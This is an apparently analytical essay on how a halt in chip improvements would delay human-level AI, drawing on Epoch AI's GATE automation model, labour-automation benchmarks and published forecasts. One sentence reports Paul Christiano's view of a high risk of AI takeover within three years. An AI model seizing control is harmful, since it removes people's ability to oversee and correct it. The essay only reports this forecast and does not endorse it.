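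Events since then have weakened parts of the argument. Nesov also doubted that reinforcement learning would give models new abilities rather than bring out existing ones, but the method has continued to drive gains in coding and mathematics. Four cloud companies now expect to invest over $700 billion in 2026, so a $140 billion system in 2028 now looks plausible. Construction times may be less of a limit too. In its 2025 article on lead times, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion data centre in late 2029 or 2030, but it now expects the site to surpass today's largest by January 2028.

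Spending still can't keep growing at recent rates for long. Higher spending than Nesov expected delays the slowdown by a few years, but only a very profitable form of AI could prevent it.

### What an economic model adds

In *GATE*, Epoch AI's model of automation, output rises when AI automates work, and investors can put part of the extra output into more chips and research. An optional setting makes investors uncertain about how much compute it takes to automate work, which holds back large early investments.

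The model also lets chip progress fade gradually. It multiplies the growth rate of chips' price-performance by

(log *H*max − log *H*) ÷ (log *H*max − log *H*₀)

where *H* is today's computation per dollar, *H*₀ is its starting level and *H*max is the physical limit. Halfway to the limit on a logarithmic scale, chips improve at half the pace that the same research would otherwise bring. If the limit were a thousand times today's level and progress began at 41% a year, chips would be 4.6 times as good after five years, compared with 5.6 times without a limit. After 20 years they would be 78 times as good instead of about 960. A limit of this kind barely affects a forecast for the next few years, but it changes a long one a great deal.

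Buying more chips can only partly make up for such a slowdown, because in GATE the cost of expanding rises faster than the square of the rate of investment. The stock of chips also loses about 30% of its capacity each year, so it needs constant replacement. Epoch AI explains in the model's documentation that better software raises the output of every chip already installed, while a better chip design helps only when someone buys the new chips.

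In GATE, AI automates tasks gradually rather than reaching human level at a single moment. Once effective compute passes a threshold, each doubling automates the same share of tasks. If the threshold were today's effective compute and full automation took a million times as much, automating each tenth of the tasks would require roughly quadrupling effective compute. At the growth rates used above, a halt in chip progress would delay the first tenth by just over a month and the last by about a year. Revenue from automating the early tasks could therefore pay for more chips before most of the delay built up.

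Running a model for longer can also replace some training. In GATE's example, a system that uses 100 times as much compute per task matches one with ten times as much training. By the formula above, that saves about a year. But the system would be expensive to run, so it might not meet a definition of human-level AI that includes cost.

### How far away is human-level AI?

The millionfold gap may be much too large. The Remote Labor Index measures how often human evaluators judge an AI agent's work on real freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, to be at least as good as a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 when it announced the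 model in November 2026.

The index came out in October 2025, so the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% took about a year. At the rates used here, effective compute grows about 11-fold in that time. If human-level AI needed only one or two more increases of that size, the gap would be 10-fold or 100-fold, and a halt in chip progress would add only two to four months. But some of the improvement came from better software around the models, and the projects they still fail may be much harder than the ones they complete.

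AI models look less capable in tests on ordinary office work. Epoch AI tested models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to find the relevant context and use the same kinds of tools as the staff. In October 2026, the best two earned 65% of the available marks on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the newest models still fell short a month later. Partial marks can overstate how much work AI saves, because a report with a serious flaw may take a person nearly as long to repair as to write.

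Models showed a similar weakness in judgement in METR's November tests. Newsroom America reports that models designed evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and that they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can't easily fix this with reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer. More compute may help less with such tasks than with coding.

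Differing definitions of human-level AI add to the disagreement. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) concludes that Fable 5.2 is "almost" artificial general intelligence, which he defines as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do on a computer. He notes that this definition excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

The forecasts are correspondingly far apart. Forbes Australia reported in November 2026 that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Such a takeover would presumably require AI at or above human level in most respects, though his warning is not a median forecast. *METR Time Horizons* gives a median of three years to artificial general intelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave medians of 2047 for superforecasters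 and 2050 for experts, assuming the milestone comes this century. The panel used a stricter definition than Mollick's and answered in April and May 2026, before the newest models came out.

### Why the date decides how much chips matter

The table shows how much each forecast would be delayed if chips stopped improving at the end of 2026, assuming the forecast would be correct if they kept improving. For a date three years away, recent growth rates continue throughout. For later dates, they continue until the end of 2029, when the number of chips and training time stop growing. The last column gives the one-time gain from specialised chips that would cancel the delay.

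| Date with improving chips | Algorithms after 2029 | Delay if chips stop improving | Gain needed to cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2029 | – | 6 months | 2.8× |
| Start of 2047 | 3× a year | 6 years | 960× |
| Start of 2050 | 3× a year | 7 years | 2,700× |
| Start of 2047 | 1.7× a year | 13 years | 960× |

If human-level AI is three years away, most of the chips that will train it are already on sale or in development, so a sudden halt in chip progress is unlikely to matter much. Even if progress did halt, a developer that still pays Nvidia's full prices could make up for almost all of the lost progress by switching to specialised chips (ASICs), provided they delivered their full theoretical advantage.

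Chip progress matters more on the longer timelines because it has two decades to compound and because other sources contribute less growth after 2029. A 2.5-fold gain from ASICs would save about eight months if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, or about a year if they slowed to 1.7-fold. ASICs alone could not replace chip progress, because that would take a further 960-fold gain, and designers have demonstrated nothing close to that.

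The long delays depend on compute holding AI back until 2047. With threefold algorithmic progress, effective compute would grow by a factor of nearly 10¹⁴ by then, far more than the factor of 10¹² that separated the AI of 2020 from Cotra's requirement. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2047 may believe that the gap is closer to 10¹⁴, or that algorithms will slow down sharply, in which case chips matter even more. But they may expect AI to lack something that compute can't provide, such as sound judgement on problems without checkable answers. Better chips then wouldn't shorten the wait, and the end of Moore's law would add little to it.
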